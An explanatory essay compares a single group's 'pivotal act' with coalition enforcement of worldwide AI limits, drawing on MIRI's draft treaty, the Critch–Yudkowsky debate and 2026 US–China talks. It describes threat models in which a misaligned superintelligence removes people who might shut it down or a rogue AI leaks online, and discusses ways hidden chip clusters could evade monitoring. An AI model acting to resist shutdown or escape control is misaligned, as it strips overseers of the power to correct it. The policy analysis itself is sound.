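# Whether coalition enforcement of AI limits differs from a unilateral pivotal act

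## What a pivotal act is and what coalition enforcement is

In AI safety, a pivotal act is an action that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects. In arguments about superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, the phrase usually has a narrower sense: the first group to build a safe and powerful AI uses it to stop every rival AI project in the world. Coalition enforcement is a political alternative in which several states agree on limits to AI development, watch for breaches together and stop anyone who exceeds the limits, including those who never signed the agreement. Either arrangement gives someone the power to halt AI work anywhere on Earth. People who fear superintelligence disagree about how much it matters whether one group or several governments hold that power.

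### Why a limit would have to hold everywhere

Both proposals start from the claim that one unsafe superintelligence, built anywhere, would endanger everyone. The first step in the argument for this claim is that AI can far exceed human ability. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues this partly from biology. Evolution did not shape the human brain for science, and people are poor even at mental arithmetic. The birth canal also limits the brain's size, because it could not keep widening without eventually hindering walking. By contrast, an AI developer can sometimes get ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that train and run most large AI models).

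Researchers in this camp hold that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the goals its builders intend, and that one with the wrong goals would have reason to get people out of its way, since they might switch it off or build a competitor. On this view, borders would not contain it, so a country that bans superintelligence at home gains little protection from a careless laboratory abroad, and a limit that covers most of the world's projects may be hardly better than no limit.

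Each step has its critics. Someone who expects AI to improve slowly enough for people to correct mistakes, or who thinks well-behaved AIs could contain a badly behaved one, has much less reason to want a worldwide limit, and so less reason to want either a pivotal act or coalition enforcement. But worry about losing control of AI is no longer confined to nonprofits. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November 2026 in which, VOA reported, he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Wang wants researchers to leave the "default path" and build technology that gives people more autonomy. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, reposted the essay and went further, saying Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.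 A US ban would bind American laboratories, but the argument from danger would still apply to laboratories elsewhere.

### The billion-year test

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, set out the original meaning of "pivotal act" in Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). He defined it as an act that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". Its opposite is an existential catastrophe, which makes a large negative difference over the same span. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann Hypothesis would be good, but neither would be a pivotal act because neither would change the danger from superintelligence.

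Yudkowsky explains the idea of a pivotal act with a deck of cards in which a few aces stand for superintelligences, black for disastrous ones and red for good ones. The dealing continues until an ace or some other card ends it. A joker that permanently kept any ace from appearing would matter enormously, though not necessarily for the better. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal. One that raised it from 50 to 51 per cent would be welcome but not pivotal, and one that slowed the dealing by one per cent would not be pivotal either.

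He calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning that people should refuse to stretch it because he expects them to have motives for doing so. Suppose a funder offers grants for AI safety. A researcher who knows how to write a paper on unemployment among truck drivers may argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile to one another, and that hostility makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Even if every link were true, the paper would be one small input among thousands. If it counted as pivotal, the grants would go to work that people already knew how to finish.

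His example of something that does qualify as pivotal is an AI that copies fifty human researchers into software and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, giving them about 27 years of working time per calendar day. It qualifies because they would no longer be racing the rest of the world at equal speed, even though they might still fail to solve alignment.

"Pivotal" at first covered both good and bad decisive events, which left researchers without a precise term for the good ones. By late 2021, according to Arbital, they were using it for good events that "upset the current gameboard", either by securing a win or by drastically raising the odds of one. An attempt that backfires is therefore not a pivotal act, and may be a catastrophe. People debating whether a group should carry out a pivotal act are in practice debating whether it should attempt one without knowing the effects over the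 next billion years. Yudkowsky grants that nobody can put solid numbers on such effects and that the reasoning has to be qualitative.

The definition also leaves out who acts. Yudkowsky developed it around an engineering question about which single task to give an AI, so that an AI built to do that task and not certain others would be much safer to build than one with free rein. That question doesn't involve consent, law or authority. His list of potential pivotal acts includes a very large improvement in human intelligence, which need not involve stopping anybody. It also includes using a limited AI to prevent the origin of all hostile superintelligences, "in the nice case" only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. In arguments about enforcement, the term now usually has this second meaning. His original borderline cases include a unified world government with a powerful monitoring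 regime for dangerous technologies, which is close to worldwide enforcement. He doesn't say why it is borderline, but a plausible reason is that monitoring gives people more time without deciding how they use it.

Some alignment researchers would rather drop the term "pivotal act". They object that it puts an artificial break into a continuous range of actions and draws people towards heroic schemes. They expect most AI safety to come from many layers of protection, each of which stops some failures from spreading, as in a nuclear power plant. Defenders of the term answer that no gradual path leads from the present to a good outcome, and that a collection of modest measures can feel like a plan without ever ending the danger. The dispute bears on treaties, because a treaty that lets a few states inspect one another's data centres resembles a layer of protection, while one that lets its members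 shut down any project on the planet is more like a single decisive act.

### "Burn all GPUs"

The usual example of a pivotal act is burning or melting all the GPUs in the world. In Yudkowsky's version, an AI designs microscopic self-replicating machines that spread through the open air, destroy the chips and do nothing else.

He calls this example unrealistic, because machines operating in the open world would have to cope with so many details that making them safe would take far more alignment work than some other act of similar power. He uses it to be frank about how large an act he thinks is necessary and how frightening that is. In his view, any act strong enough lies outside what mainstream politics is willing to discuss, and an alarming example at least does not hide this. Because the example is obviously unworkable, he can also discuss the scale of such an act without recommending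 a particular one.

Destroying every GPU once, as in the example, would leave factories free to make more, so a real attempt would have to maintain the halt until somebody chose to lift it. The nearest government would presumably arrest the team and seize its AI as soon as the chips began to fail, unless a state already backed the team or the AI could hold states off. "One group" may therefore mean a company, a company with a government behind it, or a government, and these compare very differently with a treaty.

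### Coalition enforcement and its vocabulary

In coalition enforcement, several states jointly detect and stop AI development above agreed limits, both in member states and elsewhere. Such a limit would often be a cap on the size of a training run, measured by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) its chips perform. To stop a breach, the coalition could use measures ranging from inspections and trade restrictions to sabotage or military force, and draft treaties describe these measures in some detail.

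In this debate, a defector is a state or group that develops AI beyond the limits, whether or not it ever accepted them. Examples include a member state that hides a data centre, a company that secretly trains an oversized model on a member's territory, and a state that never joined the treaty and builds in the open. The word is misleading because it suggests a broken promise. A non-party is a state that has not joined the treaty, and one that trains no large models is not a defector. The hard case for a coalition is a non-party that exceeds the limits, because the coalition cannot justify force against it by anything it agreed to.

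A hegemon is a state strong enough to make and enforce rules for other states. A singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which may be a state, an alliance or an AI. A world with a hegemon is not a singleton as long as some rival can successfully defy the hegemon. If an alliance reliably decided as one body and nobody could defy it, the world would be a singleton without a hegemon. Theorists dispute whether lasting enforcement must end in a hegemon or a singleton.

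The AI researcher Andrew Critch, a critic of pivotal acts, uses the term "pivotal process" for reaching the same outcome through many institutions that act separately. Arguments for preferring governments to a single group usually rest on legitimacy and accountability. Legitimacy is the right to rule or to use force, as distinct from the power to do so. An enforcer is accountable when someone outside it can demand reasons, judge them and impose penalties.

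### Where diplomacy stands at the end of 2026

No coalition of this kind exists, and no treaty sets a binding limit on how far anyone may develop AI. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are still at the stage of talks. In May 2026, Beijing confirmed that the two would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, prompted by a shared worry about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, the two governments agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next meeting due by November, and on a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, not ASI in the strict sense.) *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"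 dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that the White House did not say what kind of incident would call for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

These arrangements have no verification or enforcement. An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, rather than arms control. The model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban Missile Crisis. American leaders used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation, and Barack Obama used it in 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the US election. Such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.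 The same analysis finds little appetite for anything stronger. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and AI is harder to police than missiles because it has so many civilian uses and cheating is difficult to detect.

Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks, prevent misunderstandings and let the two sides compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The aims he listed did not include a ceiling on development or a way of stopping third countries.

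The Shenzhen talks have so far produced two further statements but no agreed text. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must take part in any military decision that involves AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that VOA found the agreement in none of the written statements from the talks, and that neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would also establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but again gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). The day before, he had said in a speech to Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it (News, *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*,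 2026). The two positions are compatible if he means an understanding between two leaders with no international body above them, which would be quite different from a coalition that enforces limits worldwide.

The United States tries to hold back China's AI for its own advantage. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, with smuggled chips adding another 7 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the rules violate understandings between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures. The controls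 are not coalition enforcement, because Washington accepts no matching limit on itself. They also fall far short of a pivotal act, because they slow one rival without stopping it.

On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom, also signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. It concerns secure access to the inputs for AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Florida. The chip dispute is still unresolved, and the content of the "joint guardrails" has not been announced.

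## How a treaty coalition would stop a state that refuses

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, is the most detailed article-by-article draft of a binding agreement between the United States and China. It proposes that the two countries lead a coalition of states that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people can develop it safely. The halt would cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both powers might gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

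The drafters offer the text as an illustration and call its numbers best guesses. Arms-control treaties often leave the threat of force implicit. This text states it explicitly because the drafters think the agreement depends on deterrence and that clear rules make deterrence work better.

### The limits

The first limit applies to training runs, the computations that turn data into a working AI model. Members would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only techniques from an approved list, and obtain written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of models that existed before the agreement. Anyone can already download many of these models, so a coalition could not stop people from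 using them, but it could stop large modifications.

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low, at 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, and developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use training computation as a proxy.

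The second limit applies to hardware. Under the draft, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be housed at a site that the government has declared and inspectors can visit. Owners would keep their chips and could go on running existing models. Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work to check that nobody was training a forbidden model. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

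Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but both Washington and Beijing would have to agree to any sale of chip-making equipment. Washington would have to give up its current chip controls on China. The plan lists the loss of the American lead in AI as one of its drawbacks.

Under the third limit, members would forbid research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, since better algorithms would let people build dangerous models with fewer chips. They would also forbid designing better AI chips and developing ways to spread a large training run across many unmonitored sites. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, could continue. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and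 place auditors in some organisations. The team estimates that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. It thinks large secret projects would probably be discovered, but a handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might not be.

### Who may order what

An Executive Council would govern the coalition. The United States and China would be its first members and could admit others. All its active decisions would require consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body led by a Director-General would run the inspections and maintain the technical rules, and either the United States or China could veto the Body's decisions. The Council could invite other states to its discussions, but they would have no vote.

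| Decision | Who makes it | Limit on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Allow a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors | Either side can refuse |
| Change a threshold urgently | Director-General | Lapses after 30 days without the Council's approval |
| Inspect a suspected site in a member state | Council, by consensus | At most 20 inspections per state each year |
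| Find a violation, demand chips or call for sanctions | Council, by consensus | Follows a complaint and a chance to reply |
| Amend the agreement | Council, by consensus | Other members can only make suggestions |
| Sabotage or attack a project | Any member state, on "credible evidence" | Council reviews the action afterwards |

The last row is surprising because an inspection would need the consent of both great powers, but an air strike would need the consent of neither. The Council could recommend an attack, but a member could also launch one without asking. Afterwards the Council would judge whether the attack was necessary, proportionate and properly aimed. Since the Council acts by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

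Scher and colleagues hope that short deadlines for complaints, of hours and days, will persuade members to wait for a ruling. They concede that no agreement can stop a state from taking action it considers necessary for its own security. Their clause would therefore regulate action that governments might take anyway, and other members would promise not to retaliate against the attacker.

A larger council would not necessarily stop one member from attacking alone. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the council 15 seats. Five go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and the rest to elected states from different regions. A simple majority could order an inspection, so no single power could block one. All member states would also vote on policy and the budget at an annual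 conference. Yet the clause on force is nearly identical to the other version's, and any one member could still attack on credible evidence.

### A state that stays out

The MIRI team expects few states to stay outside an agreement that both the United States and China support. Members would gain security and access to AI hardware, and the coalition could put economic pressure on states that hesitated to join. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, is a special case because of its disputed status. The team suggests that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections without signing, as it already does under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

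The terms for other outsiders are harsh. Only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Members would normally not sell AI chips or the machines that make them to a non-party, and would need the Technical Body's permission to sell it other advanced chips. A non-party could still rent computing power in a member state under the same monitoring as everyone else, although the coalition could also end this access.

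India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the NPT and built nuclear weapons. North Korea signed, withdrew and built them too. The world has lived with these failures, but Scher and colleagues think it could not survive even one with superintelligence. They therefore want members to do more than promise not to help outsiders. Members would have to assist reasonable measures against a project in an outside state, or at least not obstruct them. They would not have to spy on outsiders. Scher and colleagues assume that fear would give governments enough reason to do so.

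The draft covers states outside the treaty by counting any AI development that exceeds the training limits without the Technical Body's permission as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose. If a government that never agreed to the limits exceeded them to train a model for translating its national languages, any member could target the project. Whether a treaty can lawfully do this to a state that did not sign it is a separate dispute.

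A member could withdraw after 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and afterward it would face the same threat of force as any other non-party. The paper acknowledges that a determined government might refuse to cooperate, as North Korea did, and mentions stronger safeguards that it leaves out of the agreement. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, or members could keep important hardware in third countries, which would confiscate it if the owner withdrew.

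### From export controls to air strikes

Export controls apply to every non-party from the start, without any accusation. If a state began working towards superintelligence anyway, members would turn to diplomacy, trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans, and could appeal to the UN Security Council. If those measures failed, they could sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy the hardware by military force.

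The draft sets conditions on these last steps, which it calls Protective Actions. An attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to limit harm to civilians where practical. It could not annex territory or use the attack to overthrow a government. It would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. The action would end when the coalition certified that the project had stopped, when the target verifiably gave up its chips, or when the attacker itself decided that the threat had passed.

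Members would promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as a provocation. A non-party and its allies outside the coalition would have made no such promise, so a strike on the non-party could still start a war.

Scher and colleagues point to past attacks on weapons programmes. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel, wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010. Both countries bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. In 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq after it obstructed UN weapons inspectors. These cases show that states will sometimes use force to stop a weapons programme, although Scher and colleagues caution that a precedent does not prove that a method works. These efforts also unfolded slowly. The strikes on Iran came 15 years after Stuxnet, and the bombing of Iraq came seven years after the Gulf War, which had led to the inspections.

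An AI project might not leave enough time for the milder steps. The draft allows members to skip them in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and a large training run could easily qualify.

### Three days to the limit

Suppose a non-party has a data centre with 10,000 H100s. At the 2025 price the chips would cost about $300 million, and they would draw about seven megawatts of power. Assume that each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second, which is about 40 per cent of its rated speed at a common level of numerical precision. Together they perform 4×10^18 operations per second, so the time to reach the ban is:

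10^24 ÷ (4×10^18) = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days.

The same 10,000 chips would pass 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, in about 42 minutes. Sixteen chips at the same speed would need about 18 days to reach that level and nearly five years to reach the banned level. This gap is the reason to tolerate 16 chips and treat 10,000 as an emergency.

Scher and colleagues assume that each chip works about two and a half times as fast, because developers can train with less precise numbers and keep the chips busier, so their estimates are shorter. The last column below gives their deadlines for governments to find and register clusters of each size on members' territory, counted from the day the agreement takes effect.

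| H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP at 4×10^14 per chip | Time at the rate of Scher and colleagues | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 290 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Year 2 |

At their rate, the deadline for each cluster size falls close to when a cluster that large could finish a forbidden run. A non-party would not register anything, so the coalition would have to learn about its chips in other ways.

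The coalition would have a fair chance of finding the refusing state's data centre. Large data centres stand out in satellite images because of their cooling equipment, heat and power lines, and by one assessment, intelligence services can probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. But heat and power use give only clues about what the chips are computing. To know that a forbidden run had begun, the coalition would probably need an informant or access to the computers.

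Suppose an informant reports the run on its first evening. An intelligence agency has to decide whether to believe the report and then persuade its own government, which has to persuade its partners or act alone. If the suspect were a member, the agreement would give it 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, so the run could end before the explanation was due. A non-party would not have to answer, and the coalition would have no right to inspect its site. Sanctions could not take effect in the remaining two days. Only a cyberattack or military strike prepared beforehand could interrupt the run, and the decision to launch one would rest on very little evidence.

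Crossing the limit would not in itself be a catastrophe, since developers have trained many models above 10^24 FLOP. A run 100 times larger would keep the same 10,000 chips busy for about 290 days, so if only runs of that size were dangerous, the coalition would have months for negotiation and sanctions. The limit is much lower because nobody knows where the danger starts. A state could therefore break the rule in three days but might need much longer to build anything dangerous. A government considering an air strike would have to decide how much weight to give that difference.

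### Why the chips come first

Since a coalition could not count on interrupting a run, the draft focuses on the acquisition of chips, which takes longer. A state that wants 10,000 chips has to buy, smuggle or make them, and making them is very hard without outside help. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate the market for the specialised memory. If the governments with authority over these companies cooperated, an outsider would need years to build its own industry, and others would probably notice.

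Controlling new chips would not be enough, because people already own a great many. A hidden stock of old chips would remain just as dangerous even if new ones soon outnumbered them. Scher and colleagues therefore want members to find their existing clusters and move the smaller ones into a manageable number of sites. This would also help the coalition deal with a member that broke the rules, because its chips would already be under observation and other states would know which buildings to disable.

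Smuggling is the obvious weakness of these controls. By one estimate, between 100,000 and one million H100s have already reached China despite American export controls. The state in the example would need between one and ten per cent of that number. China would help enforce the new controls, closing the largest known market for smuggled chips, but chips that have already disappeared would remain hard to trace.

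The draft is less clear on whether a member could attack a data centre before training began. It permits action against a state that "imminently intends" to pursue superintelligence, and it counts violations of the rules on chip ownership as well as training. But it presumes a forbidden aim only when somebody develops AI beyond the training limits, so owning the hardware may not be enough to justify an attack. If the non-party said that its 10,000 chips only ran existing chatbots, a member would have to show that the government planned something else, or wait for a training run that might take three days.

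The proposal considers a more drastic option, in which governments would destroy all AI chips and close the factories that make them. A defector might then need a decade or more to start again, which would give the coalition far more time to respond. The proposal rejects this option because people would lose the benefits of current AI, and because it assumes that inspectors can distinguish permitted uses from forbidden ones. If that assumption is wrong, the coalition would have much less warning than if the chips had been destroyed.

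### A treaty with no provision for force

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder arrangement called the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The governments' AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, would set a computing threshold and examine every model above it during development. If they judged a model too dangerous, the member state where the developer worked would have to make the developer pause. Like the MIRI team, Scholefield, Martin and Barten think their treaty would need both the United States and China, but their list of provisions contains nothing on force or on states that refuse to join.

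The proposal leaves the threshold to the safety institutes. The other proposals it reviews set thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The 10,000 chips in the example would pass the lowest in about four minutes and the highest in about 29 days, so the choice of threshold largely determines how much warning anyone would get.

Scholefield and colleagues favour attracting members with trade advantages and a share in the benefits of AI. Under one scheme they discuss, approved states would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. This might discourage a government from staying outside, but it would not interrupt a training run. A conditional treaty would also give states less reason to refuse, because they could keep building larger models as long as those models passed the tests. However, Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that current methods cannot certify a model as safe, so the institutes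 might approve a dangerous one. The MIRI draft avoids relying on such judgements by banning large runs outright, but more governments would want to break that rule.

### The authors' own doubts

Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They judged that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to accept a halt. They sketch one possible gradual route, without predicting that governments will follow it. It starts with a joint declaration and early work on verification, moves on to secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, and only later reaches binding limits. The new US–China incident channel would be an early step on this route.

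Delay could also make the plan obsolete. It focuses on training because, in August 2025, its authors thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Once models are that capable, a coalition would also have to police how people use them, which is harder than checking whether somebody is training a new one. Governments negotiating now would have to judge again whether existing models have reached that point.

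The paper warns that states might run secret projects even if every important state signs. It expects China to assume that the United States is hiding chips, and the United States to assume the same about China. Large sites are easy to find, but the paper expresses uncertainty about finding clusters of 1,000 chips and says that those below 100 may be quite difficult. The treaty text gives members 120 days to gather all covered clusters, yet the paper's timetable allows two years to track down the smallest. The text also offers lighter physical inspection for sensitive sites, such as military data centres, because governments would probably refuse anything stricter. A government that wanted to cheat would have good reason to put its project in one of these sites.

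The paper proposes that members offer asylum to anyone who exposes a hidden project, in the hope that informers would make up for some of these gaps. It says that it is still hard to predict how well the system would work, and that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project succeeding against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

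## The argument that a successful coalition regime is a pivotal act

If governments carried out the MIRI draft in full, the world would end up much as it would after a laboratory's pivotal act. Nobody could build a superintelligence without the enforcer's permission, and anyone who tried would face sabotage or attack. Some people in AI safety conclude that the treaty and the pivotal act are the same kind of thing. Their argument has four steps:

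1. An event is a pivotal act because of its effect, which is to improve humanity's long-run prospects decisively. It does not matter who brings the effect about.
2. A coalition that stopped every defector would have this effect, because no unsafe superintelligence could appear.
3. The coalition would achieve this by using force, or threatening it, against those who refuse the limits.
4. A successful coalition would therefore have carried out a pivotal act, with several governments as its authors instead of one group.

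The claims about effect alone imply that the regime is a pivotal act. The claim about force is a response to people who picture a treaty as something everyone has agreed to. If a treaty also coerces people, anyone who objects to a laboratory's use of force has to object to the treaty as well, or explain how the two cases differ.

*My current theory of change to mitigate existential risk* (2023), a post by the pseudonymous alignment researcher mesaoptimizer, favours government limits on AI research over unilateral pivotal acts. It argues that the limits might buy a decade or two, while unilateral pivotal acts would destroy trust and speed up the race. A commenter gave a short form of the argument, replying that pivotal acts are not inherently unilateral and that any conventional moratorium that really helped would be a pivotal act. mesaoptimizer answered that "unilateral" meant an act that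 would surprise nearly everyone who now has influence over the world. mesaoptimizer has since disowned the post's reasoning, though not its main claims. The dispute goes back to a 2022 exchange between Critch and Yudkowsky.

### Critch's case against the lone laboratory

In April 2022 Critch published *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, a reply to people who wanted the first laboratory with safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) to shut down all the others by force. He had met at least a dozen people who meant this seriously. Others joked about it in a way that left listeners unsure whether they were serious.

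He used "force" to mean methods that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. A laboratory could hack its competitors and destroy their data. It could send tiny robots to find and wreck their hardware without directly hurting anyone, or flood the media with campaigns that led governments to shut the competitors down by legal means. It could also demonstrate one of these powers and tell its rivals to stop "or else".

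Most of his objections concern the years before the laboratory has such an AI. It would have to hire people who could tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and other institutions would not want to work with them. As the team grew, new employees who voiced ordinary doubts would be suspected of disloyalty by their colleagues. If the team did obtain a powerful AI, its members would feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut them down or defend themselves, and might act rashly. People who left would tell other companies about the plan, and staff there might then fear for their own safety and take greater risks to build such an AI first.

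Critch accepts most of the reasoning behind the plan. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if one project built a safe AGI and the rest carried on, one of the others would probably build an unsafe one. But he thinks the world, not the winning laboratory, would be responsible for letting them carry on, so the laboratory need not stop them itself. Long before it had AGI, it would probably develop surprising abilities that it could show to influential outsiders, who could then help to regulate the technology. Critch wanted these efforts to come from "a broader base of consensual actors", a phrase he adopted after a reader objected to the word "legitimate".

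Critch does not reject force. He thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. His examples of an emergency are an AGI that has leaked onto the internet and "an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely". He objects to AGI laboratories planning this. Since an irresponsible nation might well be a non-party, his position already allows for the most contentious part of coalition enforcement, the use of force against non-parties.

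One reader replied that people who talk about pivotal acts assume most organisations do not share their fear of AI. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations is no help if they have no way to persuade it. On this account they are more pessimistic than Critch about what evidence can achieve, rather than making a logical mistake. Another commenter described the choice as a trade-off between technical and political ability. A person who could build a perfectly safe superintelligence in a basement would need nobody's agreement, and a ruler who already controlled the world would need no powerful AI to stop other projects. Any realistic plan needs some of each, and more of one if it has less of the other. Critch welcomed this idea. It fits the comparison with a treaty well, because a treaty relies mostly on political ability and a laboratory's pivotal act mostly on technical ability.

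### The pivotal process and the "world global dictatorship"

Critch's second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022), separates the result from the way people reach it. A pivotal outcome is a state of the world that puts humanity on a safer path. Bringing it about would be a pivotal act if one institution did it alone, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each put part of it in place.

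Critch's example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would become much more secure, and a network of EMP emitters would physically shut down any equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI agents. A company that imposed this on the world would have committed a pivotal act. But one group might design the emitters while different governments installed them on their own territory, and that would be a process rather than a single act. Critch thinks the process would be safer because it could happen piece by piece, and easier because nobody would see a single group preparing to change the whole world. He does not predict that humanity will manage it, and he assumes for the sake of argument that the immune system would make humanity safe.

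Yudkowsky did not accept the example. In the first comment on the post, he asked how the "world global dictatorship" running the emitters would monitor every computer, what violence it would use on countries that refused, whether it would send drones to kill political leaders who opposed it, and who would control the drones. In his view, the immune system sounded gentler than "burn all GPUs" only because Critch had left it vague.

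This is a good objection to the example, because the emitters would protect nobody from a rogue AI in a country that had refused to install them. Someone would have to install them there by force or strike from outside. Another commenter, apparently an engineer, thought that non-nuclear EMP devices still need explosives, which would make the network resemble a set of missiles. A system in the United States that responded to a rogue AI in Russia or China would be firing into another nuclear power.

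But Yudkowsky's questions establish only that this outcome needs coercion, not that the number of parties doing the coercing is irrelevant. Other participants in these debates made a stronger claim, that a team able to carry out any real pivotal act would have to become a world government backed by AI. They argued that even if the team released machines that kept hunting for GPUs, people would design chips the machines did not recognise. If they are right, the outcome itself requires governing, and a coalition would have to govern too. Whether lasting enforcement needs a world government is a separate dispute.

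A defender of pivotal acts in the same thread welcomed the idea of a process but did not want people to rule out single acts. He argued that plans with many participants are harder to analyse and can fail at more points. Committees might also slow down the most careful project while reckless ones continued. He distinguished actions that are unlikely to cause harm from actions that are unlikely to be followed by harm. For example, when American regulators blocked early COVID-19 tests, they reduced the harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing led to much greater harm. He estimated that if something saved humanity, there was a 2 to 5 per cent chance it would be a process. One of his opponents gave about the same figure for planned pivotal acts, and neither showed how he had reached his estimate.

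Another commenter thought the argument could not progress without a specific proposal. The stereotypical pivotal act has a clear outcome, in which no other group has the hardware to build AGI, but Critch had offered no equally clear outcome that a process could plausibly reach.

### Yudkowsky's questions, put to an actual treaty

Three years later, Scher and colleagues at the institute Yudkowsky co-founded drafted a proposal specific enough to answer most of his questions. Under it, the United States and China would have inspectors monitor large groups of AI chips, not every computer, and member countries could attack a refusing country's project but not overthrow its government.

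The draft treaty is therefore much less vague than the immune system, and it openly provides for violence. Its methods resemble those Critch attributes to a rogue laboratory. The table compares his list with Article XII of the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty, the clause on force in the version with a 15-seat council.

| Aim | A laboratory, in Critch's list | States, under *Article XII* |
|---|---|---|
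| Disrupt the project's computers | Hack competitors and destroy their data | Cyber operations to sabotage AI development |
| Remove the hardware | Tiny robots that find and destroy it | Seizure of chip clusters, or military attack |
| Apply outside pressure | Media campaigns for legal closure | Sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans, appeal to the UN Security Council |
| Deter the project in advance | Show the weapon and threaten to use it | Publish the conditions for using force |

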